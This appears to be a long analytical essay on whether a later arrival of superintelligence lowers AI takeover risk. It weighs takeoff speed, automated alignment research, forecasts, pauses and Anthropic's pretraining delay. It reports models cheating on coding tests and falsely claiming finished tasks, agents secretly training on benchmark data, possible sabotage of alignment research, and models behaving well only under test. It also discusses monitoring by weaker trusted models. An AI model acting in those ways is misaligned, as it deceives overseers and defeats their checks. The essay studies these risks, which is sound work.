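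Developers' tests of their own models give firmer evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 results on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 per cent of samples. These results show that developers released models with faults they knew about and could measure. They don't show that either model has a hidden long-term aim, and the two figures can't be used to rank the models because they measure different behaviour.

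An earlier date would also give institutions less time to prepare. Forethought expects that in 2027 governments would have adopted little AI, the United States would have made no major public investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement would cover transformative AI. By 2035, governments would have had a decade of experience with AI at least as capable as today's. How much that helps depends on what they see in that time. If AI improved slowly until 2039 and then improved suddenly, governments might have prepared for the wrong technology.

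It is less clear how the date affects competitive pressure. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. The company then couldn't rely on its lead to give it time for safety work. A later date would leave more time to improve security. But Forethought thinks an American company would very likely be first in 2027, while China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead in 2045, so the race could be closer at the later date.

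The time available to correct faults depends mainly on the speed of takeoff. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy for early AGI that gives top priority to catching and fixing misaligned models, in case developers can't prevent misalignment altogether. Suppose four generations of models separate the first automated researcher from superintelligence, and investigating each one properly takes three months. In a four-year takeoff, developers have a year per generation, enough to investigate a model, retrain it and investigate it again. In an eight-month takeoff, they have two months, so the next model is ready before they have finished investigating the last. An eight-month takeoff would leave too little time whether it began in 2028 or 2040, unless the extra years produced faster ways to investigate.

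Faster progress also weakens a related safeguard. Forethought thinks the most practical defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help train them. The larger the jump between generations, the less a weaker model is likely to notice.

### Why 2028 could be less dangerous

Forethought's best counterargument is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Current models learn from human writing and so acquire a detailed understanding of what people value, which later training can build on. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would lack this understanding. A superintelligence that arrived in 2028 would be more likely than a later one to be developed from today's models, which researchers have already studied.

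But if automated researchers fit ten years of algorithmic progress into 2028, the superintelligence they build could differ from today's models as much as a system built by people in 2038 would. The argument is therefore more reassuring about the first automated researchers than about the superintelligence. Forethought still concludes that the risk of AI taking over is probably lower with a later date.

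Another argument for an earlier date is that few companies can build the most advanced AI today, so they could more easily agree on precautions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, partly because coordination would be easier. This advantage shrinks over time because more groups can afford a given capability every year, but it lowers the risk only if the few companies cooperate.

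Altman's other reason was spare hardware, often called a compute overhang. If an enormous number of chips already exist when someone discovers how to build AGI, companies can immediately run it on all of them, and capabilities jump. An earlier discovery means fewer chips to run it on and a slower takeoff.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines this with a model where an explosive takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability. Investing more makes the takeoff significantly faster if it would start before investment peaks. If investment would have peaked by then anyway, investing earlier doesn't change the takeoff's top speed. So an early takeoff may be gentler if AGI turns out to need little hardware, but companies can't get that benefit by spending more to reach AGI sooner. In the model, unused software improvements are also a larger reserve than unused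 chips, and a takeoff uses them up faster.

The hardware argument has weakened since 2023, because companies have built so many data centres that a takeoff in 2028 would probably already have plenty of hardware.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says every major AI company plans to use AI to figure out how to make AI safe. If this succeeds, losing twelve years of human research matters much less, because AI could do the equivalent research during the takeoff.

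*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI can do part of this work. Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero overall if even one benchmark score failed to improve, and Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

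For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the score on a benchmark they had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, whose ideas covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. The result is therefore better evidence that AI can search through many methods cheaply than that it has better ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

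AI monitors detected cheating, such as agents secretly training on benchmark data, in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. That rate is manageable when a benchmark can expose a bad method. Chen and colleagues chose which faults to study partly because public benchmarks already measured them.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the most important parts of alignment research have no such benchmark. Nobody can safely put a superintelligence in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then combine that evidence to judge whether the next model is safe. People make systematic mistakes at both steps. AI trained to win people's approval will tend to make the mistakes people don't notice, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

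Combining evidence is particularly risky when it all comes from similar AI systems. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it has a chance of about 1 in 3,000 of passing them all. But copies of the same AI may have designed every test and given them all the same blind spot. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a blind spot that lets the model pass everything, its overall chance of passing all five is about 1 in 10. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the error, but here people might discover it only after they had put a misaligned model to work.

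The AI doing the research could also be misaligned and sabotage it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models do this when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. Such tests are valuable, but a model that recognised one could behave well until the real work began.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers have a real chance of overcoming these problems. He would start with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs, then use the results to help automate the conceptual work that they can't check this way. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible routes to that second stage, and regard both as unsolved research problems. Developers could train AI on work that is easy to judge and hope it does equally well on the rest, or they could break hard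 judgments into parts that people can check.

Even if people can check the work, checking takes time. Cotra says in her 80,000 Hours interview that checking everything slows progress, while not checking gives AI the power to take over. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research has to speed up as much as capabilities research does.

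Suppose AI speeds up all capabilities research, but only the part of alignment research that people can check quickly. The rest continues at its old pace, and neither part can replace the other. The table shows how much faster alignment research would become.

| Share of alignment research that AI speeds up | Capabilities research is 2 times faster | Capabilities research is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
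| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |

In the first row, alignment research goes a third slower than capabilities research when capabilities research doubles in pace, and more than 80 per cent slower when capabilities research goes ten times faster. Automated alignment research is therefore a better reply to worries about an early date than to worries about a fast takeoff. AI that can help with alignment research should exist shortly before superintelligence, whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2040. How well the reply works depends on how long people can use such AI before it becomes too capable for them to check.

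### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

No published survey or forecasting study seems to have measured conditional risk well. The most direct figures come from a public Metaculus forecasting question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022).

| When AGI arrives | Forecast existential risk from AGI |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
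| 2060–2099 | 15% |

By these figures, AGI in 2028 would be about three times as dangerous as AGI in 2040. Nearly all the fall in risk comes before 2040, which suggests the forecasters expected the first decade or so of extra time to help much more than later decades.

However, the figures are weak evidence. The question won't be settled until 2125, so forecasters get no feedback on their accuracy and have little reason to take great care. The question also covers every existential risk from AGI, including deliberate misuse, and didn't ask forecasters to assume a particular takeoff speed. The difference between 50 and 16 per cent could therefore arise entirely because forecasters expect early takeoffs to be faster.

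Comparing people who expect AGI soon with those who expect it late doesn't solve this problem. Someone who thinks powerful AI is easy to build and hard to control may predict an early date and a high risk without thinking a later date would lower the risk. A better survey would ask each person for four probabilities of misalignment, one for each combination of arrival date (2028 or 2040) and takeoff length (six months or five years).

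### Which reasons depend on the date

| Reason | Effect of an earlier date on risk | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years of human alignment research | Raises it, if the extra years would have brought progress | Date |
| Unprepared institutions | Raises it | Date and speed |
| Competitive pressure | Unclear | Date and the size of the leader's advantage |
| Less time to correct faults | Little by itself | Speed |
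| Resemblance to systems already studied | Lowers it | Date, but a fast takeoff weakens the effect |
| Fewer companies able to build it | Lowers it, if they cooperate | Date |
| Less spare hardware | Lowers it slightly at most | Date, through its effect on speed |
| Automated alignment research | Little by itself | Speed and whether people can check the work |

Some reasons that depend only on the date favour an earlier one and others favour a later one, but together they probably favour a later date by a modest amount. There is a stronger case that a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one, because speed leaves less time for nearly every safeguard, including help from AI itself. So a slow takeoff starting in 2028 could well be safer than a fast one starting in 2040.

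Someone who has moved their forecast earlier should therefore consider what kind of evidence caused the change. News that companies are building data centres faster than expected mainly affects the forecast date. Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, such as METR's report on Anthropic, also makes a fast takeoff more likely, so it is a better reason to raise the estimate of conditional risk.

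## Calculating how much of the risk comes from the date

Let p(t) be the probability that superintelligence arrives in year t, and c(t) the conditional risk if it does. The risk from superintelligence that arrives by year T is a sum over all the years up to then:

R(T) = p(2027) · c(2027) + p(2028) · c(2028) + … + p(T) · c(T)

A catastrophe is counted in the year superintelligence arrived, even if the catastrophe happens later. Premises about growth, automated research and takeoff mostly determine p, and premises about misalignment and taking control mostly determine c. Human response affects both, since a ban would lower p and a company that switches off a dangerous model would lower c.

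### Three worked cases

The numbers in these cases are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose superintelligence can arrive only in 2028, 2038 or 2048, or never. An early forecast gives these outcomes probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. A late forecast gives 20, 30, 40 and 10 per cent.

First, suppose the conditional risk is 30 per cent whatever year superintelligence arrives. The risk by 2030 is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent, under the early forecast and 6 per cent under the late one. But under both forecasts, superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of arriving eventually, so the total risk is 27 per cent in either case. The late forecast only moves 12 percentage points of that risk from before 2030 to later years.

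If conditional risk instead falls by one point for each year of delay, it is 30 per cent in 2028, 20 in 2038 and 10 in 2048. The risk by 2030 doesn't change, because an arrival in 2028 is as dangerous as before. The total is now 18 + 4 + 1 = 23 per cent on the early forecast and 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 per cent on the late one. The late forecast has 12 points less risk before 2030 but five points more afterwards, so its total is seven points lower.

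If conditional risk is set at 1 per cent throughout, the total falls to 0.9 per cent with either forecast's dates.

| Conditional risk | Risk by 2030, early forecast | Risk by 2030, late forecast | Total risk, early forecast | Total risk, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in every year | 18% | 6% | 27% | 27% |
| 30% in 2028, falling one point a year | 18% | 6% | 23% | 16% |
| 1% in every year | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

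Timeline premises therefore mainly determine how urgent the problem is. In the first case, a safety programme that won't produce anything useful until 2035 comes too late for 18 of the 27 percentage points of risk on the early forecast, but for only six on the late one. Two people who agree that the total risk is 27 per cent could reasonably disagree about whether to fund the programme.

Premises about alignment determine the eventual level of risk, unless delay changes them. If it does, the effect of the date depends on how fast conditional risk falls. If researchers were almost certain to solve alignment by 2038, so that conditional risk was 1 per cent from then on, the total risk would be about 18 per cent on the early forecast and 7 per cent on the late one. With the Metaculus forecasts of risk by arrival date (50, 28 and 16 per cent for these three years), the totals would be 37 and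 25 per cent.

A premise about whether superintelligence will ever arrive changes the total risk directly. If the chance of it ever arriving were only 45 per cent, every total in the first case would halve. A claim that AI will permanently stop short of superintelligence therefore lowers the total risk much more reliably than a claim that superintelligence will take longer to arrive.

### Locating a disagreement

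When two people give very different figures for the total risk, a reader can compare their estimates of each factor to see which differ most. This requires studies that ask the same people about both arrival and risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute has done several.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The table gives each group's median forecasts, where an existential catastrophe means extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The third row is the first divided by the second.

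| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% | About 1 |
| Implied risk if powerful AI exists by 2100 | 0.13% | 23% | 170 |

On these figures, the whole disagreement is about conditional risk. The concerned group's answer to another question fits this. Their median estimate of the risk was 25 per cent at the start of the project, and it would fall to 2 per cent if experts they trusted agreed by 2030 that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment.

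But "powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, which is less than superintelligence. Many sceptics expected the remaining tasks to take much longer. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The third row therefore depends on an unstated assumption about timelines. Suppose the sceptics gave superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 80 per cent. Dates would then account for a factor of 16 in the difference between the groups' risk estimates, and conditional risk for only a factor of about ten.

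A fixed deadline such as 2100 also makes later risk look like safety. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. The concerned group expected nearly all of that risk before 2100, whereas the sceptics expected most of it later. This resembles the first worked case, in which the totals match but the dates differ. The similar totals don't show that the groups nearly agree about extinction, though, because the wider set includes many outcomes that people would survive.

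The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament allows a more direct comparison, because a follow-up survey asked participants to assume that a milestone would be reached by a given date. Hadshar, in a write-up with the institute, gives respondents' median estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. Without any assumption, superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.225 per cent and AI experts put it at 2 per cent, about nine times higher. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave 1 and 6 per cent, so most of the gap remained. Assuming that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070, they gave 1 and 3 per cent, a threefold gap. Disagreement about whether that growth would happen therefore accounted for about half of the original gap in multiplicative terms. How much of the gap the date explains can depend on the milestone chosen, and neither result is precise, because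 fewer than 25 experts answered.

The newest figures suggest that experts think delay does more than postpone the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel for the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow one it is still only a capable assistant.

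| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

If slow progress only postponed the danger, the ratio should keep falling towards one for later deadlines. It stays at five after 2050, even though the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 75 per cent chance of arriving by 2065 if it does arrive this century. These forecasts look more like the second worked case than the first. But the scenarios change both the speed of progress and the date, so they can't show which of these the experts consider dangerous.

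The same method works on a single person's estimate. Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI that seeks power put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. According to Hadshar, Carlsmith gave 65 per cent to the premise that building sufficiently capable AI would become possible and affordable by 2070, and 40 per cent to the premise that AI that avoids seeking power would be much harder to build than AI that seeks power but still looks attractive to use. Being certain of the first premise would raise the total only to 7.7 per cent, while being certain of the second would raise it to 12.5 per cent. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, notes that Carlsmith raised his total to above 10 per cent a year later, a change that earlier dates alone can't explain.

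### Errors in multiplying premises

Multiplying the probabilities of premises is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. People often estimate each one separately, which usually makes the result too low when the premises share a cause. Suppose alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it's hard, there is an 80 per cent chance that a superintelligence is misaligned, an 80 per cent chance that tests miss this, and an 80 per cent chance that nobody can correct it later. If it's easy, each chance is 20 per cent. Each premise then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying them gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26 per cent, which is higher because each premise, if true, makes the others more likely.

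Yudkowsky calls the misuse of long chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 per cent chance, which multiply to about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Silver probably hadn't allowed for how much four successes would reveal about Trump's strength.

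Yudkowsky identifies two further errors. One is overlooking other possible routes to the conclusion that skip a stage. The other arises because people tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, so anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into more stages. If a premise has a 50 per cent chance and someone splits it into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 71 per cent. If they give each part 50 per cent instead, the combined probability falls to 25 per cent, even though they have learned nothing new.

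Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had considered other routes and found them unlikely. He wanted more evidence of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is fair, since one commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting competition, used the method all the time. Long chains are risky mainly because each extra stage needs another conditional judgment, and people are bad at making those.

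People who are worried about AI can make the same mistake in the other direction. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticises the argument that we are very unlikely to avoid a fatal failure because about two dozen things will change as AI becomes dangerous. If each change independently had a 90 per cent chance of being harmless, the chance that all 24 were harmless would be 8 per cent. But a training method that still works after the first ten changes will probably work after many of the others, so the true chance could be much higher.

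One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues named the two habits "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned group listed everything that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five steps at 50 per cent each, the first gives a 3 per cent chance of extinction and the second gives 97. A reader can check for this problem by estimating the chances of catastrophe and survival separately. If they don't add up to about 100 per cent, at least one of the lists contains bad estimates or leaves out a route to its outcome.

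Some survey figures shouldn't go into the formula because they aren't probabilities of the outcome. One question covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress. If everyone is sure that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid, the average answer is 25 per cent, but that doesn't mean there is a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress. Readers found this kind of error in *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected it.

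### Moving the date by 20 years

A reader can also test an argument without using probabilities, by adding 20 years to each of its dates and keeping everything else the author believes. Any claim that no longer follows depends on the date.

Part of Aschenbrenner's warning would still hold if automated researchers arrived 20 years later than he expects. If the jump from automated researchers to superintelligence still took about a year, companies in the late 2040s would have as little time to correct a mistake as he expects them to have around 2028. But he thinks alignment is solvable, so on his view 20 more years of research should lower the risk. Much of his advice would no longer apply today. AI companies would still need to protect their models from spies eventually, but they wouldn't have to rush, and the United States would have little reason to decide now where to put the data centres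 of 2047.

The forecast in *AI 2027* fails the test because its dates are much of what it predicts. Its account of how Agent-4 becomes misaligned could still hold in 2047 if companies were still unable to set their models' goals directly. The later plan from Larsen and his colleagues, for a verified slowdown that stretches the transition over a decade, would also still make sense as a plan, and governments would have much longer to negotiate it.

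Yudkowsky and Soares give no year that could be moved later, but their conclusion still assumes that people understand AI about as well as they do today. Adding 20 years to their colleague Bensinger's 5 or 15 gives 25 or 35, still short of the 50 he thought might be enough. A later date weakens the case for their proposed ban less than the case for Aschenbrenner's advice. Better algorithms would keep making the ban harder to enforce, which is some reason to start early even if the date is distant.

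The test also works on sceptics, by moving their dates earlier. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament raised their median extinction risk more than fourfold when they assumed AGI by 2070, but only to 1 per cent. Better evidence of rapid progress would therefore do little to persuade them that extinction is likely without evidence about what such AI would do.

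## Deciding whether slower progress lowers the risk or only delays it

A thought experiment can move a date back by 20 years and hold everything else fixed, but other things happen during a real delay. To judge delays, it helps to separate state risks from step risks, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). People face a state risk for as long as a situation lasts. Asteroid strikes are an example, because waiting twice as long roughly doubles the chance of one. People face a step risk once, when they pass from one situation to another. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

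Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Waiting lowers it only if people do something useful meanwhile, such as alignment research. Waiting also prolongs exposure to state risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-aligned superintelligence might greatly reduce. Suppose some other existential catastrophe has a probability h each year until superintelligence arrives, and the conditional risk after a delay of D years is c(D). The chance of surviving both is:

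S(D) = (1 − h)^D · (1 − c(D))

If conditional risk is 30 per cent today, the chance of survival without a delay is 70 per cent. If h, the yearly risk from other dangers, is 0.1 per cent and conditional risk falls by one percentage point a year, a ten-year delay raises the chance of survival to 79 per cent. If conditional risk doesn't fall, the same delay lowers that chance to 69 per cent. If conditional risk falls at the same rate but h is 2 per cent, the delay lowers the chance of survival to 65 per cent, because the other dangers outweigh ten years of successful safety work.

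A yearly risk of 2 per cent amounts to 87 per cent over a century, far more than most people who study these dangers expect. But AI just short of superintelligence could raise h, for example by helping many more people make biological weapons. Stopping at that level for ten years would then be more dangerous than stopping at a level where AI gives little such help. If the first superintelligence doesn't prevent others, each later developer also takes the risk of building one.

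### What each kind of slowdown changes

Trends can flatten without anyone deciding to slow down. If investors stop paying for data centres, safety researchers get more time, but companies may also cut safety jobs, and governments may lose interest. Other groups keep catching up with the leaders, so more of them could be near the frontier when progress resumes. Few unused chips would build up in this case. If progress instead stalls because training methods stop working while companies keep buying chips, a better method could later run on all of those chips at once. Nobody can arrange in either case for progress to resume only when the safety work is ready.

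When one company pauses, its staff get more time, but its rivals carry on and its lead shrinks. Its chips probably go to experiments or customers, so little unused hardware builds up. Whether the pause makes the world safer depends on which companies benefit from it. If the risk is 20 per cent when a careful company reaches superintelligence first and 30 per cent when a careless rival does, and the careful company has a 60 per cent chance of being first, the total risk is 24 per cent. If a pause cuts the careful company's own risk to 19 per cent but lowers its chance of being first to 50 per cent, the total rises to 24.5 per cent.

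In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't consider this a genuine call to slow down.

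An agreed limit that applies to every AI developer gives safety researchers time without letting a rival take the lead, and governments can keep it in place until a safety milestone is met. But developers that are behind can keep catching up until they reach the limit, so many companies may be ready to cross it at the same time. Chips and unused research can also accumulate while the limit is in place.

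### The overhang objection

That accumulation is the basis of a common argument against pauses. Suppose an agreement freezes the size of training runs for five years while sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year. When the agreement ends, companies can train models with about 98 times more compute. They might then skip several generations of models that they would have built without the freeze, and people would lose the chance to find and fix faults in each one.

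One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger models. If spending stayed flat, better chips alone would multiply sales of computing power by about 1.4 each year, or by 5 over five years rather than 98. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues against pausing and predicts that a pause would end the investment boom and leave only the gradual improvement of chips. That would be a real loss, but it would also make the overhang much smaller. Critics of a pause can't assume both that it would end the boom and that companies would keep stockpiling hardware at the boom's pace.

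Another reply is that governments could lift a limit gradually. If they let training compute grow at its old rate of 3.2-fold a year after the freeze, companies would take about four years to use up even a 98-fold overhang. The danger is greatest when an agreement collapses or one party breaks it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. That depends on the takeoff. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the risk is 50 per cent after a fast takeoff and 20 per cent after a slow one, and that each is equally likely, so the overall risk is 35 per cent. A pause lets researchers cut both risks by five percentage points, to 45 and 15 per cent. If the overhang raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 60 per cent, the overall risk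 falls to 33 per cent. If it raises that chance to 80 per cent, the overall risk rises to 39 per cent. The pause leaves the overall risk unchanged if the chance of a fast takeoff rises to about 67 per cent.

Better algorithms may be the more serious overhang. Researchers can keep discovering them without large training runs, and Larsen and colleagues warn that developers who haven't agreed to any limit could get them through spies or leaks.

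### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no incident prompted it.

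Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The gap between six weeks and three days arises because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers keep running smaller experiments with the help of existing models, and by January they will have better methods to put into the large run. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them for those six weeks. Suppose the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current best one. Getting it 42 days late would then lose them 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half, days of research. If the new model would make research 50 per cent faster, they would lose 21 days of work at the old pace, which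 would take two weeks to make up at the new one. The same six-week delay could therefore matter more once each model speeds up research more.

According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Amodei also expects the continuing research to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it. This needn't contradict Lifland, because one model can reach customers a month late, which hurts Anthropic commercially, while the date when AI becomes dangerous hardly changes.

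Most of the benefit must therefore come from what Anthropic does with the time. Rojas reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In six weeks, a hundred people provide about 12 person-years of work. By comparison, if conditional risk falls by one point for each year of delay, three days of delay would lower it by less than a hundredth of a point. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for time to be used this way after earlier, temporary changes of pace at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across the frontier, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

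As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei recommends that legislation set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. A waiting period delays progress more than a single late training run does because it applies to every new model.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
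|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The figures for the first two milestones are Lifland's medians. Those for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their agreement with Lifland's figures isn't independent evidence. Gould and Bostock say the effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two, but they conclude that these proposals wouldn't gain that much.

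Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. The comparison is fair as a judgment of the delay, but it leaves out the many automated tests that developers can run on a new model in two weeks, before it can influence the design of its successor.

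### Limits and ways round them

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they reached a concrete safety milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that gives an example of such a milestone, a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning.

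Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomes shared measurements but makes three criticisms, which oaoage summarises:

- Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can change its figure by altering how it trains a model or formats the test.
- A limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

The last is the most worrying because it applies even to a company that follows the rules honestly, and because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also notes that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a loss limit set now would come too late to prevent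 the software feedback loop.

Companies could also game the measurement. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so gives zero probability to any text containing it, which makes its measured loss infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but a company could hide a model's ability in subtler ways, or obscure it unintentionally by changing the training objective for honest reasons.

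Companies also split text differently, which makes their models' losses harder to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one company splits it into 100 fragments and the other into 130. Their average losses per fragment are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second model appears far closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz still prefers loss to compute as the basis for a limit, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Larsen and colleagues also support the proposal despite its faults, because a weak common standard can be improved. Kaplan wants a complete scheme to make up for the faults by combining loss with measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

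Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for capabilities research. Such a cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, which evaluators can't yet do reliably. How much it slows progress depends on what it covers. Greenblatt's formula gives experiment compute an exponent of 0.45, so halving experiment compute alone slows software progress by only 27 per cent, and halving the pace requires a cut of nearly 80 per cent. If AI does all the research and the cap also covers the chips that run the AI researchers, halving the compute halves both labour and experiments, which halves the pace of progress.

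A company could evade a cap on compute for capabilities research by labelling its experiments as safety work or hiding them among the computations it runs for customers. It could also put its chips back into capabilities research as soon as the cap ended. More efficient experiments would weaken the cap even if nobody cheated.

A waiting period is easier to audit. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then use the model only for safety tests for a fixed number of days. The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one that completed the wait, so a company couldn't avoid it through a series of small improvements. The company could still secretly use the model for other work during the wait, so the auditor also needs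 records of what the company's chips are running.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified slowdown, goes much further. Axios describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its Plan A, governments reach an international agreement before they seriously regulate their own companies. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that starting with domestic regulation may be better in practice, though. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

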